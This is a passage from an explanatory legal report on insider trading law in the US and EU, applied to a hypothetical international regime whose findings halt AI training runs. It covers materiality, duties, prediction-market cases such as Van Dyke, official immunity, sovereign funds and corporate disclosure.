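*Geltl* differs from *Basic* in how it treats unlikely events with large effects. The European judges did not let a large effect make up for a low probability when deciding whether information is precise, because they wanted to keep precision and price effect as separate conditions. Suppose a halt has a 1% chance of happening and would halve a developer's value. An American court could weigh the probability and the effect together from the start, whereas a European court would first ask whether the halt was a realistic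 prospect, and might stop there. The difference shrinks once an inspection has begun. The inspection is an existing event, so a court can call it precise without predicting anything, and the chance of a halt then counts towards its effect on the price. A European prosecutor would therefore presumably build the case on the inspection.

### When nobody knows which way the price will go

A finding could push the developer's shares either up or down. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber) of 11 March 2015* (2015), known as *Lafonta v AMF*, deals with this kind of uncertainty. Wendel, a French company, signed swap contracts with four banks that exposed it to gains and losses on Saint-Gobain shares it did not own. The banks bought 85 million of the shares as a hedge, and Wendel later acquired more than 66 million, or 17.6% of Saint-Gobain. The French market regulator, the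 AMF, fined Wendel and its chairman, Jean-Bernard Lafonta, for keeping the plan to acquire this stake secret. Lafonta argued that the plan was not precise information because nobody could have predicted whether publishing it would raise or lower Wendel's share price.

The court disagreed. It held that information is precise if it gives a basis for judging whether a significant price effect is likely, in either direction. The requirement of precision excludes only vague or general information. Otherwise, people could use uncertainty about the direction as a pretext for not disclosing information, and profit in the meantime. A year earlier, a British tribunal had taken the opposite view in *FCA v Hannam*, as Clifford Chance's *Inside information what is precise has just become more uncertain* (2015) explains.

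The court's view makes financial sense, because options let people bet on the size of a price move without predicting its direction. Suppose a developer's shares trade at $100, and an official pays a total of $6 for an option to buy a share at $100 and an option to sell one at $100. If the finding sends the price to either $85 or $115, one option is worth $15 and the official gains $9. The official loses money only if the price stays between $94 and $106, which the official knows is less likely because a finding is due.

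### Probability times magnitude, step by step

Suppose a supplier's shares are worth $100 if there is no finding and $95 if the body confirms one, a fall of 5%. Suppose also that the chance of a finding is 10% when an inspection opens, 60% once the draft records that the run has met the trigger, and 95% when enough delegates have promised to approve the draft. Multiplying each probability by 5% gives expected falls of 0.5%, 3% and 4.75%.

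Those figures would be right only if investors had thought a finding impossible. Usually the share price already allows for some chance of one, so what the news adds is the change in probability:

expected move ≈ (probability given the news − probability investors already assume) × 5%.

The table compares a quiet period, when investors put the chance at 2%, with a period after newspapers have reported trouble, when investors put it at 30%.

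| News | Probability of a finding | Uncorrected move | Move if investors assumed 2% | Move if investors assumed 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An inspection opens | 10% | −0.5% | −0.4% | +1.0% |
| The draft says the trigger is met | 60% | −3.0% | −2.9% | −1.5% |
| Delegates promise to approve it | 95% | −4.75% | −4.65% | −3.25% |

In the nervous period, the first piece of news raises the share price because investors had overestimated the risk. Someone who knew only that inspectors had found little so far could buy shares and expect a profit. The draft loses about half its effect once investors have half guessed its contents.

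Share prices also move without any news. Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier's daily moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2%. Moves of at least 0.4% in either direction then happen on about five days in six, moves of at least 2.9% on about one day in seven, and moves of at least 4.65% on about one day in fifty. Real share prices make large jumps more often than a bell curve predicts. The effect of the inspection's opening would be indistinguishable from ordinary daily moves, while the effect of the promised votes would probably stand out.

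The courts have refused to set a numerical threshold, such as one standard deviation, for when information becomes material. The U.S. Supreme Court cited an official committee's advice that materiality cannot be reduced to a numerical formula. In 2011, in a case against the drug maker Matrixx, it refused to make statistical significance the test for whether reports of harm from a product are material, according to Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*.

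There are good reasons for this beyond judicial caution. A 3% daily move is ordinary for a small, heavily indebted cloud company but would be remarkable for a short-term government bond. Comparing a move with the usual noise also tests whether an outsider would notice the effect, whereas the legal question is whether a reasonable investor would use the information. On the assumptions above, someone who knew that news worth −0.4% would come out that day and bet on a fall would win about 58% of the time. Professional traders accept odds like that, and 0.4% of a company worth $750 billion is $3 billion. A defence lawyer would answer that 0.4% is too small to matter, and might well win that argument for the supplier's shares.

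If a finding would lower the developer's share price by 30%, however, the opening of the same inspection in the quiet period implies an expected fall of (10% − 2%) × 30% = 2.4%. An inspector who sold shares in both companies that morning might therefore have broken the law with only one of the sales.

Nobody would know these probabilities when deciding whether to trade, and a court would have to reconstruct them afterwards. Under the preamble to EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), courts should consider what a reasonable investor could have known beforehand, including how reliable the source was. An anonymous complaint would therefore count for less than a draft by the body's own evaluators. The later price move can help show whether the information was price-sensitive, but authorities should not use it against people who drew reasonable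 conclusions at the time. If Lafonta had instead sold shares, the absence of a later price fall would not have been enough to clear him.

### All-clears, inspections and secrets

A finding that a run has not met the trigger satisfies the first three elements as easily as a finding that it has, so whether it is inside information depends on the price effect. In the quiet period, such a finding would raise the supplier's shares by about 0.1%, and few people would call it inside information. In the nervous period, it would raise them by about 1.5% and the developer's by roughly 10%. The wording also matters, because investors might sell on a finding of "not met, but close", which clears this run but suggests the next one might meet the trigger.

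A regular timetable would make all-clears more price-sensitive. Under the regulation's preamble (EUR-Lex text), a publication may be inside information before release if the market routinely expects it and it helps to form prices, or if it gives the views of a recognised institution. If the body reported on every developer each quarter, investors would wait for the reports, and even an unremarkable one would be valuable to someone who had it a day early.

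Whether the opening of an inspection counts as inside information depends mostly on why the inspectors came. If they visit every large data centre each quarter and everyone knows it, investors learn nothing from another visit. A challenge inspection is different because it starts from a government's suspicion. Suppose one in three challenge inspections ended in a finding. News of such an inspection would raise the probability of a finding from 2% to 33%, which would move the supplier's shares by about 1.6% and the developer's by more than 9%.

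A request that the Council turned down is harder to judge. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited rulings that treated mere overtures as immaterial, including one about an offer to negotiate that the other company never acknowledged and that was withdrawn within two days. But the Court also deferred to the view of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the U.S. market regulator, that a possible merger can matter to investors even if none follows. A rejected request would still reveal that a government suspected a hidden run, and that government might ask again.

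Much of what the body knows would be secret without being inside information. An evaluator might learn which intelligence service first noticed a run, or read a frightening transcript that only confirms a published result. If information doesn't change the probability of a finding, the change in probability times the magnitude is zero, however large the magnitude. In *Basic* the court called the need for secrecy irrelevant to materiality, so a "top secret" stamp is not evidence either way.

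The evaluator would still have to think about other companies. A transcript of the model breaking into a widely used security product might not change the finding but still be very bad news for the product's maker. Evidence that the developer had trained its model with a tenth of the usual computing power could hurt chipmakers, as DeepSeek's figures did in January 2025.

### Working it out from public clues

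A trader might see officials searching cars outside a data centre, notice that a developer has cancelled a conference talk, and bet against its shares. In Europe this is generally lawful, since the regulation's preamble says that research based on public data is not in itself inside information. Cadwalader's *Expert Networks and Insider Trading Probes* explains that under what American lawyers call the mosaic theory, an investor who combines immaterial pieces of information to reach a material conclusion has not broken insider trading law, even if some of the pieces were nonpublic. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, likewise allows its members to act on conclusions drawn from public information combined with nonpublic information that is not material.

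The mosaic theory offers little protection if one of the pieces is material by itself. Raj Rajaratnam, who founded the hedge fund firm Galleon, relied partly on it and received an 11-year prison sentence. The law firm Tucker Ellis suggests that he probably didn't need to piece anything together, because people were leaking him material information. The firm also describes *SEC v. Steffes*, a case about employees who worked out from clues inside their company that it was about to be sold.

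A data-centre engineer who sees thousands of chips go idle on the day inspectors arrive is in a similar position to those employees. The engineer infers a halt order without being told of one. But only people who work there can see the idle chips, which may be the one clue that matters that day.

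## Who would be barred from trading on a finding, and where does the law run out?

The engineer who sees the idle chips works for a hyperscaler that expects its staff to keep what they see in the data centre confidential. In the United States, trading on that information would betray the employer's trust and probably break the law. A stranger who overheard the engineer grumbling about it on a train could trade freely. American law allows people to trade on knowledge that others lack unless doing so breaks a duty to somebody, so a prosecutor has to identify who was owed that duty for each person who learns of a finding. Under European law, liability depends mainly on what the trader knew.

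### Duties in American law

The U.S. Supreme Court settled the American approach in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a financial printer, guessed the names of takeover targets from documents that left them blank, and made about $30,000 by buying the targets' shares. The court threw out his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares.

Directors, executives and employees owe their own company's shareholders a duty not to trade on material nonpublic information. A researcher at a listed developer who sees a model approaching a halt trigger therefore can't sell the developer's shares before the public knows. The same applies to outside lawyers and consultants while they work for the company.

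Inspectors and evaluators who work for the international body have a duty to the body, though not to those shareholders. *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) concerned a partner in a law firm whose client was planning a bid for Pillsbury, the food company. James O'Hagan bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He had no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but the Supreme Court held that he had defrauded his firm and its client by secretly using their information, which lawyers call misappropriation. An evaluator who promises the body confidentiality and then bets against Nvidia would deceive the body in much the same way, although there seems to be no decided case about a treaty organisation. The court accepted that a person who tells the source beforehand that they are going to trade deceives nobody, and so does not commit this particular offence.

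Tipping is harder to punish. In 1973 a former officer of Equity Funding, which sold life insurance, told the analyst Raymond Dirks that the company had faked much of its business. Dirks looked into it and talked openly to clients, who sold more than $16 million of the company's securities before the scandal broke. In *Dirks v. SEC* (1983), the Supreme Court cleared him because the officer had wanted to expose a fraud, not to gain personally. Someone who trades on a tip breaks the law only if the insider gave it for a personal benefit and the trader knows or should know that. *Salman v. United States* (2016) made the benefit easier to prove when relatives are involved. An investment banker had passed secrets to his brother, who passed them on to Bassam Salman. The court held that giving information to a relative who trades on it counts as a personal benefit, even if the insider receives no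 money in return.

An evaluator might read a draft finding, believe the public is in danger, and send it to a campaigner they have never met. The campaigner might then mention the finding to a donor who runs a hedge fund. If the evaluator only wanted to warn the public, the donor could probably sell chip shares without committing insider trading. The evaluator might still lose their job, or go to prison for breaking secrecy laws. Such leaks are more likely in AI than in corporate takeovers, because some people who test models took the job because they fear what the models might do.

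The SEC largely closed these gaps for takeovers in 1980 with a rule that bars almost anyone with inside information about a tender offer from trading, even if they owe no one a duty. The court upheld that rule in *O'Hagan*. No equivalent rule covers decisions by regulators.

### Federal officials and the Van Dyke case

The law is clearer for American officials. The STOCK Act of 2012 confirmed that members of Congress and federal employees owe a duty of trust to the government and to citizens, so a US delegate who sold Nvidia shares after reading a draft finding would breach that duty.

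Since 2010 the Commodity Exchange Act has also barred federal employees from using government information for personal gain in futures, options and swaps, which are contracts whose payments depend on a price or an event. It separately forbids anyone to steal such information from a federal agency. Lawyers call these provisions the "Eddie Murphy rule", after an actor in *Trading Places*, a film about a plot to trade orange juice futures on a stolen crop report. The Justice Department and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, both first used the rule against insider trading in 2026, according to Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026).

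The Justice Department sets out its allegations against Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a special forces soldier, in *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*. Around 8 December 2025, Van Dyke began helping to plan the capture of Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela. On 26 December he opened an account on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. He spent about $33,000 on some 13 bets, mostly that American forces would enter Venezuela or that Maduro would be out of power by the end of January. American forces seized Maduro on 3 January, and prosecutors put Van Dyke's profit at $409,881. They say he then asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming to have lost access to his email. He has pleaded not guilty.

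Van Dyke's lawyers say he was gambling. At a hearing in October, they argued that a swap must have a direct connection to an economic outcome and that Maduro's fall had none, as Fisher reports in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* (2026). The judge, Margaret Garnett, asked them to consider Venezuela's oil. She saw an official's use of secret information as the core of the alleged crime and said "the swap is just part of it". She left the swap question for the trial, according to Tupikova's *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* (2026). Debevoise's *Polymarket Insider Trading Charges Illustrate DOJ and CFTC Prediction Markets Enforcement Strategy* (2026) reports that the CFTC's enforcement director has said event contracts are swaps, but no court has squarely decided the point, according to Manatt's *The Van Dyke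 Enforcement Actions*. A contract on a halt order should be an easier case for prosecutors than one on Maduro, because the economic consequences would be visible in the price of chip shares.

The trial opened on 8 December 2026. Van Dyke's lawyer told the jury that his client had used no inside information and that nobody had yet ordered Maduro's seizure when Van Dyke placed the bets, according to ABC News' *Lawyer denies US soldier used inside information to bet on Maduro's capture* (2026). An official who bet on a halt after reading a draft finding would similarly argue that the delegates had not yet voted. If courts apply the *Basic* test to event contracts, the lack of a final decision would not be a complete defence for either of them.

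Even a conviction would leave most of the people in a halt regime outside the rule, which protects information that a US federal body holds or creates. The rule would cover an American official who traded on the copy of a finding that Washington receives under the draft treaty, but it might not cover a Brazilian evaluator who traded on the international body's own copy. A prosecutor could argue that the finding counts as US government information once Washington receives a copy, but that would be a new argument.

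### When a government's secret is not property

Prosecutors often add a charge of wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison and doesn't require proof that a tipper benefited personally. It does require a scheme to obtain money or property, and the Second Circuit held in *USA v. Blaszczak* (2022) that a regulator's confidential information is usually neither. That court is the federal appeals court covering New York, where prosecutors bring many of the country's big insider trading cases.

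The case began at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which sets what American public health insurance pays for treatments. Between 2009 and 2014, an employee, Christopher Worrall, told David Blaszczak, a former colleague who advised hedge funds, about planned cuts to those payments. Two partners at one of the funds, Deerfield, used the information to short companies that the cuts would hurt, selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less. The jury acquitted all four men of ordinary securities fraud but convicted them of wire fraud and stealing government property, and convicted three of them under a newer securities fraud statute. An appeals court upheld the verdicts in 2019.

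*Kelly v. United States* (2020) changed the result. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey officials who punished a mayor by closing lanes leading to a bridge had abused regulatory power but taken no property. The Justice Department then concluded that confidential government information is property, for most purposes, only if it has economic value to the agency itself, and that the leaked CMS information failed this test. In December 2022 the Second Circuit agreed by two votes to one. Unlike a newspaper, which loses something when the information it sells is leaked, CMS sells nothing, and it still had full control over its planned rule after the leak.

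The same opinion describes another abandoned case, in which the information was even more like a capability finding. An employee of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, took plans for winding up four banks in a severe crisis. Prosecutors dropped the theft charges because they could see no meaningful difference between the case and *Blaszczak*.

| Charge | What prosecutors must prove | A leak from a regulator after *Blaszczak* |
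|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud, or securities fraud under the newer statute | A scheme to obtain money or property | Usually fails |
| Theft of government property | The taking of a "thing of value" | Usually fails |
| Ordinary securities fraud | A breach of duty and, for a tip, a personal benefit | Available |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States | An agreement to obstruct the government by deceit | Available if the victim is a US agency |
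| Eddie Murphy rule | Misuse of federal information in futures, options or swaps | Available; the case did not concern it |

The *Blaszczak* jury acquitted every defendant of the surviving charge with the widest reach. In a separate opinion, two of the three judges also doubted whether prosecutors should be able to use the newer statute without proving a personal benefit, according to Proskauer's *Second Circuit Questions Use of Criminal Insider-Trading Statute* (2022). Van Dyke's lawyers have raised the property problem too, as Hughes Hubbard's *Marc Weinstein Examines Legal Challenges in Prediction Market Insider Trading Case* notes, and one of them asked Judge Garnett whom Van Dyke was supposed to repay.

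Whether a test result counts as property could depend on who holds it. The developer spends heavily to learn what its models can do and profits from keeping the results secret, so an employee who traded on them could face wire fraud charges. A private firm that sells evaluations could make a similar claim about its own reports. Once the result appears in the international body's draft, it looks much more like the planned rule at CMS and less like property.

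### The European rule

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation mostly avoids these puzzles. It bans trading by anyone who has inside information through their job, a shareholding, a seat on the board or a crime, and by anyone else who knows or ought to know that it is inside information. Prosecutors don't have to prove that an employer was deceived or that the tipper benefited. Passing the information on is also an offence unless it is a normal part of the person's work. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), decided under an earlier directive, the Court of Justice presumed that an insider who trades while holding inside information has used it, though the insider can try to rebut this.

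The case of Barry Switzer, an American football coach, shows how much American and European law differ. At an athletics meeting in 1981, Switzer overheard a company director discussing business with his wife. Switzer bought shares in the company, and an American court cleared him because the director had revealed the secret by accident. A European court would have asked whether Switzer should have realised that he had heard inside information.

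| Person who learns of a finding | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at a listed developer | May not trade; owes a duty to shareholders | May not trade |
| Hired evaluator, auditor or hyperscaler engineer | May not trade if bound to confidentiality | May not trade |
| Federal official | May not trade | May not trade |
| Inspector employed by the international body | Probably may not trade, but may claim immunity | May not trade, but may claim immunity |
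| Foreign delegate or ministry official | Depends on a duty to the body or to their own government | May not trade, but may claim immunity |
| Recipient of a leak | May not trade if they should know the leaker broke a duty for a benefit | May not trade if they ought to know what it is |
| Person who overhears inspectors in a hotel bar | May usually trade | May not trade if they ought to know what it is |
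| Analyst working from public clues | May trade | May trade |

The European ban also applies to instruments that trade on a European venue, wherever in the world someone deals in them. Nvidia's shares trade in Germany as well as on Nasdaq, so the ban technically covers a sale of Nvidia shares in New York by someone in Singapore, though European authorities would rarely pursue it.

### Selling the supplier instead

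Suppose an employee of Anthropic learns that a training run is about to stop and bets against Nvidia without trading Anthropic's shares. This is shadow trading, and only one American jury has ruled on it. In 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy his employer. Within minutes he bought options on Incyte, another drug company of similar size, whose shares rose when the deal became public. The SEC sued him in 2021, and a jury found him liable in April 2024. The judge fined him three times his profits, according to Patterson Belknap.

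Medivation's own policy was central to the case. It barred employees from using inside information to trade in the company's shares or those of "another publicly traded company", and then mentioned collaborators, customers, partners, suppliers and competitors. Panuwat argued that the list was complete and did not include Incyte, which made different drugs for different cancers. The trial judge read the list as a set of examples. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that one judge called the SEC's reading a "stretch" and another thought the drafters had known what they were doing. Akin's lawyers concluded from the hearing that even the judge friendliest to Panuwat would probably give him no more than a new trial. A ruling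 for the SEC would be the first by a federal appeals court to accept the theory, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

The Anthropic employee would have a weaker defence than Panuwat if Anthropic's policy used the same words as his employer's, because a chipmaker is clearly a supplier. It would be harder to show that the news mattered to the chipmaker, since a short halt at one developer might barely move its shares.

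Other trades are easier to defend. A company that maintains old banking software is neither a supplier nor obviously a competitor of Anthropic, although a halt could help its shares. A fund that holds thirty chip companies isn't the same thing as "another publicly traded company" either. If a developer's policy covered only its own shares, the SEC would have to rely on employees' general duty not to exploit what their employer entrusts to them. One of the appeal judges pressed the SEC's lawyer on whether that duty can forbid what a written policy allows, and the lawyer said the court did not need to decide.

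In Europe, shadow trading hardly needs a name, because the definition of inside information already covers news that concerns a company only indirectly.

### Betting on the finding itself

A prediction market contract pays out on the finding alone, while a share price also reflects everything else about a company. Suppose traders put the chance that the body confirms a finding at 10%, so a contract that pays $1 on confirmation costs 10 cents. An official reads a draft that raises the chance to 60%. If the contract then rises to 60 cents, a $10,000 stake earns $50,000. If the finding would lower a supplier's shares by 5%, the same change in probability lowers them by 2.5%, and short-selling $10,000 of the shares earns $250. Options on the shares would narrow the gap, and a large bet might move the price in a small prediction market. Still, an official with modest savings would find the contract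 far more tempting.

Prediction market contracts can also make information valuable even when it has no effect on any share price. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. They say he looked up confidential data for Google's annual list of popular searches and made about $1.2 million on Polymarket under the name "AlphaRaccoon". Knowing which celebrity people had searched for most would not have changed how any investor valued Alphabet. Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) describes the case as the first of its kind against an employee of a public company.

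In a case closer to the business of building models, OpenAI fired an employee who had used confidential company information on prediction markets, according to the Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI has not published the employee's name or details of the trades. Before its stock market debut, Anthropic considered making all staff sell their shares through plans fixed in advance. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* points out that this would not stop an employee from betting on the date of a model release. It would not stop an employee from betting on a halt either.

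Courts are also divided over whether states may apply their gambling laws to these markets. In July 2026 a federal court in New York refused to stop the state from enforcing its laws against sports contracts on Kalshi, a large American exchange, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *SDNY Rejects Bid To Block States From Regulating Prediction Markets*. Law360's *9th Circ. Rules Against Kalshi In Sports Wager Circuit Split* reports that the Ninth Circuit also ruled against Kalshi in August, disagreeing with another appeals court. Those rulings mainly concern sports contracts, not contracts on treaties. But if courts decide that some event contracts are not swaps, the Eddie Murphy rule would not cover bets on them, and prosecutors would have to rely on wire fraud despite its property problem.

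Some crypto exchanges offer perpetual futures, which are contracts with no expiry date, that track the estimated value of private companies such as OpenAI. A person holding a draft finding about OpenAI could use these contracts to bet against the company, possibly without giving a name. The European regulation covers instruments that trade on European venues and instruments whose value depends on those, so a contract on an unlisted developer at an offshore exchange can fall outside it. American securities law probably covers the contract, but prosecutors would have to connect the trade to the United States and identify the trader.

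### Officials with immunity

An inspector employed by the international body could face trial for trading on a finding. Staff of such organisations usually have legal immunity, for which the 1946 convention on the immunities of the United Nations is the standard model. That immunity applies to what they do in their official capacity, which does not include selling shares from a home computer.

An inspector who talks about a finding has a stronger claim to immunity than one who trades on it. Suppose an inspector on loan from a ministry tells a former colleague there about a draft finding, and the colleague's brother sells chip shares. The inspector can say that keeping the ministry informed was part of the job. In a 1999 opinion about a UN investigator whom Malaysian companies had sued for defamation, the International Court of Justice held that national courts should accept the UN Secretary-General's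 view that an act was official except for "the most compelling reasons". The head of the organisation therefore has most of the control over whether an inspector is immune. Under the 1946 convention, the Secretary-General must waive immunity when it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. The head of a new inspectorate whose main members were two suspicious governments could easily decide that a public trial of an inspector would harm its interests. The UN's archives are also inviolable. If the new body had the same protection, a prosecutor could not search its computers to see who had opened the draft.

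Delegates may have even stronger protection. A delegate with full diplomatic status can't be prosecuted in the host country, even for private acts, unless their government waives the immunity. The protection for private acts ends some time after the posting does, so a prosecutor might still bring a case later. The delegate's home country can prosecute at any time.

### States that trade

The traders discussed so far have been people acting against an employer's wishes, but a government could also trade for itself. Many states own large share portfolios through sovereign wealth funds, some of which have invested in AI developers, and the US government took a stake of about 10% in Intel in 2025. A fund that owns 1% of a supplier worth $750 billion would avoid a loss of $375 million by selling its stake before a finding that lowers the price by 5%, and the sale might look like ordinary rebalancing.

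Immunity gives a state that trades on a finding only limited protection. American law lets people sue foreign states over their commercial activities, which include buying and selling shares. In a 2023 case about the Turkish state-owned bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court held that the statute on foreign states' immunity doesn't protect them from criminal charges, though it left open whether older common-law rules might. The European regulation exempts certain public bodies when they trade for monetary, exchange-rate or public debt policy, but not when they run a share portfolio for profit.

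The difficulty under US law is finding anyone whom the state has deceived. A delegate who reports a draft finding to their government is doing what that government wants, and so is a fund manager who acts on its instructions. The SEC would have to argue that the state had promised the body to keep findings secret and not to profit from them, and that a promise between governments creates the kind of trust that *O'Hagan* protects. The draft treaty would weaken this argument by entitling the two leading governments to see everything. The Eddie Murphy rule wouldn't help much, since it bans federal employees only from trading in a personal capacity and for personal gain.

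The Santiago Principles, which a group of sovereign funds adopted in 2008, address this problem directly. They say that a fund should not take advantage of privileged information from its government when it competes with private investors, but they are voluntary. A treaty on halting training runs could make that rule binding, but someone would still have to prove that a fund manager sold because of information from the government.

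### Accusations made for profit

People can also profit from a report that never leads to a finding. A trader could sell a developer's shares short, report that its latest model has met a halt trigger, and buy the shares back when the price falls. On the assumptions used earlier, news of a challenge inspection would lower the developer's shares by more than 9%, so a short position of $10 million would gain over $900,000 even if the inspectors later cleared the model. The trader gains nothing if the report stays confidential, and so has a reason to leak it.

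Trading on one's own plan to make an accusation may be legal in the United States if the accusation is true. The trader owns the plan and deceives nobody by acting on it. In 2015 the hedge fund manager Kyle Bass challenged several drug companies' patents at the US patent office as part of a strategy that included betting against their shares. Celgene, one of the companies, asked the office to dismiss his challenges as an abuse. The office declined, because a wish to profit does not make a challenge improper.

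A deliberate lie is fraud. In 2021 a jury found another fund manager, Gregory Lemelson, liable for false statements about the drug company Ligand, which he had bet against. But a lie about an AI model would be difficult to prove, because an accuser who writes that a model "appears close to automating AI research" has given an opinion about a contested measurement, and the developer holds most of the evidence. European law is somewhat stricter. It treats false information as manipulation if the person spreading it ought to have known it was false, and it can also punish someone who airs an opinion in the media and profits from its effect on the price without disclosing an existing position.

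The body could not solve this by ignoring complaints from short-sellers, because people who want a share price to fall can also be right to be suspicious, as two scientists were about Cassava Sciences. In August 2021 their lawyer asked the US Food and Drug Administration to halt trials of the company's Alzheimer's drug, alleging that research behind it contained manipulated data. The scientists had bet against Cassava, whose shares lost almost a third of their value in a day once the request became public. The agency rejected the request on procedural grounds. Three years later Cassava paid $40 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the drug's trial results, and then the drug failed.

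A government could also make the accusation. It might request an inspection of a rival country's leading developer to slow that developer down, and any gain to its own sovereign fund would be incidental. Because the draft treaty requires consensus, the developer's government could block the request if it sat on the Executive Council. If it had no seat, there might be nobody to object.

### Evidence in another country

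A typical case would cross several borders. An official in one country tells a friend in another, who sells shares in New York through a broker in a third. Under a 2002 memorandum drawn up by the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), well over a hundred securities regulators promise to obtain brokerage and bank records for one another, identify the person behind an account, and take statements. The memorandum works well for finding out who traded, but it isn't legally binding, and a regulator can refuse a request on grounds of national interest or because its own country has already begun criminal proceedings over the same facts.

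China's securities regulator signed the IOSCO agreement on sharing enforcement information in 2007. But Chinese law forbids people and companies from sending documents about their securities business out of the country without official approval, and foreign regulators may not collect evidence in China themselves. If a trader in Shanghai sold Nvidia shares through a Hong Kong broker the day before a finding was published, the SEC could probably get the broker's records and a name. To learn whether the trader knew someone in a ministry, the SEC would need the Chinese government to help investigate its own officials. A Chinese investigator who suspected an American intelligence officer would be no more likely to get help from the US government.

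The memorandum binds only securities regulators. The body that makes findings would not be one, so the memorandum would not oblige it to tell the SEC who had read a draft and when, even if no immunity applied. Extradition usually requires that the conduct be a crime in both countries, and a country that treats a Polymarket contract as an ordinary bet may have no matching offence.

Prediction markets do leave some traces. Shortly after the raid, the press reported unusual trading in the Maduro contracts, and ABC News reports that Polymarket flagged the activity to the government. According to Skadden, Van Dyke had used a virtual private network, which hides a user's location, to reach the company's offshore site. He was an American soldier on an American base who had signed nondisclosure agreements with his own government, so investigators could find out what he knew without a foreign government's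 permission.

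## Must the developer or its suppliers disclose a finding before the body does?

An official who has read a draft finding can profit from it only until the companies concerned disclose it. US law would often let them stay silent, at least for some weeks. In the EU, a listed developer would have to announce a halt order as soon as possible, whether or not the body had published it, unless the developer met the conditions for a delay. If a treaty required the developer to keep the order secret, it might be unable to comply with both the treaty and EU law.

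### What American companies may keep to themselves

A US company may keep news to itself, good or bad, until a specific rule requires disclosure. On 17 March 1999 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to Abbott Laboratories, a maker of drugs and medical tests, threatening severe consequences unless it complied with manufacturing rules. Abbott had filed its annual report days earlier. On 29 September it told investors how serious the dispute was, and in November it agreed to pay $100 million and withdraw 125 products. Shareholders sued over the six months of silence and lost in *Gallagher v. Abbott Laboratories* (2001), where Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote, "We do not have a system of continuous disclosure."

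The Supreme Court ruled similarly in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024). The case began with a 2016 decision by the International Maritime Organization, a UN agency, to cap the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% from 2020. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulphur, but Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its filings. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its shares fell 41%. The court held that under the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence, even if some other rule required the company to speak. It gave the example of a half-truth in which a child tells his parents he had dessert when he ate the whole cake.

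Several rules could still force a developer to speak.

| Source of the duty | What the company must do | Effect on a halted developer |
|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K | Report certain listed events, usually within four business days | No item covers an order to stop research |
| Quarterly and annual reports | Describe known trends and uncertainties likely to affect results | A lasting halt would have to appear, perhaps three or four months later |
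| A sale of shares or bonds | Give investors the material facts | The developer must disclose the order or postpone the sale |
| An earlier statement | Avoid leaving investors with a half-truth | Depends on what the developer has told them |
| Regulation FD | Tell everyone what it tells selected investors or analysts | Talking to inspectors does not trigger the rule |

The 8-K list covers some consequences of a halt. A company must report the end of a major contract, but an ordinary supply contract counts only if the company's business substantially depends on it. A small cloud company that lost its one large customer would have to file, whereas Nvidia probably would not. Companies must also report large write-downs. Accounting rules generally treat training as research, which companies expense immediately, so a developer that abandons a half-trained model may have nothing to write down.

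A developer's earlier statements are the most likely source of legal trouble, because AI executives constantly talk about their next models. Appeals courts disagree on whether a company must update a statement that was true when made, but they are stricter about warnings. The Ninth Circuit, which covers Silicon Valley, has held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something "could" happen when it already has. A developer that had received a halt order could not safely repeat last quarter's warning that regulators might stop its training.

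Nasdaq, where Anthropic and Nvidia are listed, goes further than the statutes by telling companies to publish material information promptly except in unusual circumstances. But shareholders generally can't sue under an exchange's rules, and Nasdaq would be very unlikely to delist Nvidia over a few days' delay.

### Six days in April

The US licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip is the closest precedent so far for a private halt order against a supplier. Export rules let the US government impose such a requirement by notifying a single company. On Wednesday 9 April 2025, it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits on exports to China. According to the filing quoted by TipRanks, the requirement also covered any chip with the same memory or interconnect bandwidth, and officials were worried about Chinese supercomputers.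 On Monday 14 April, officials told Nvidia that the requirement would last for the "indefinite future".

On the day of the first notice, investors had reason to believe that no restriction was coming, because the radio network NPR reported that the White House had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club. Nvidia disclosed the restriction after the market closed on Tuesday 15 April, four business days after the first notice. Four business days is the usual 8-K deadline, although no item on the form mentions licence notices. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* gives both notice dates, so the public could work out the delay as soon as it ended.

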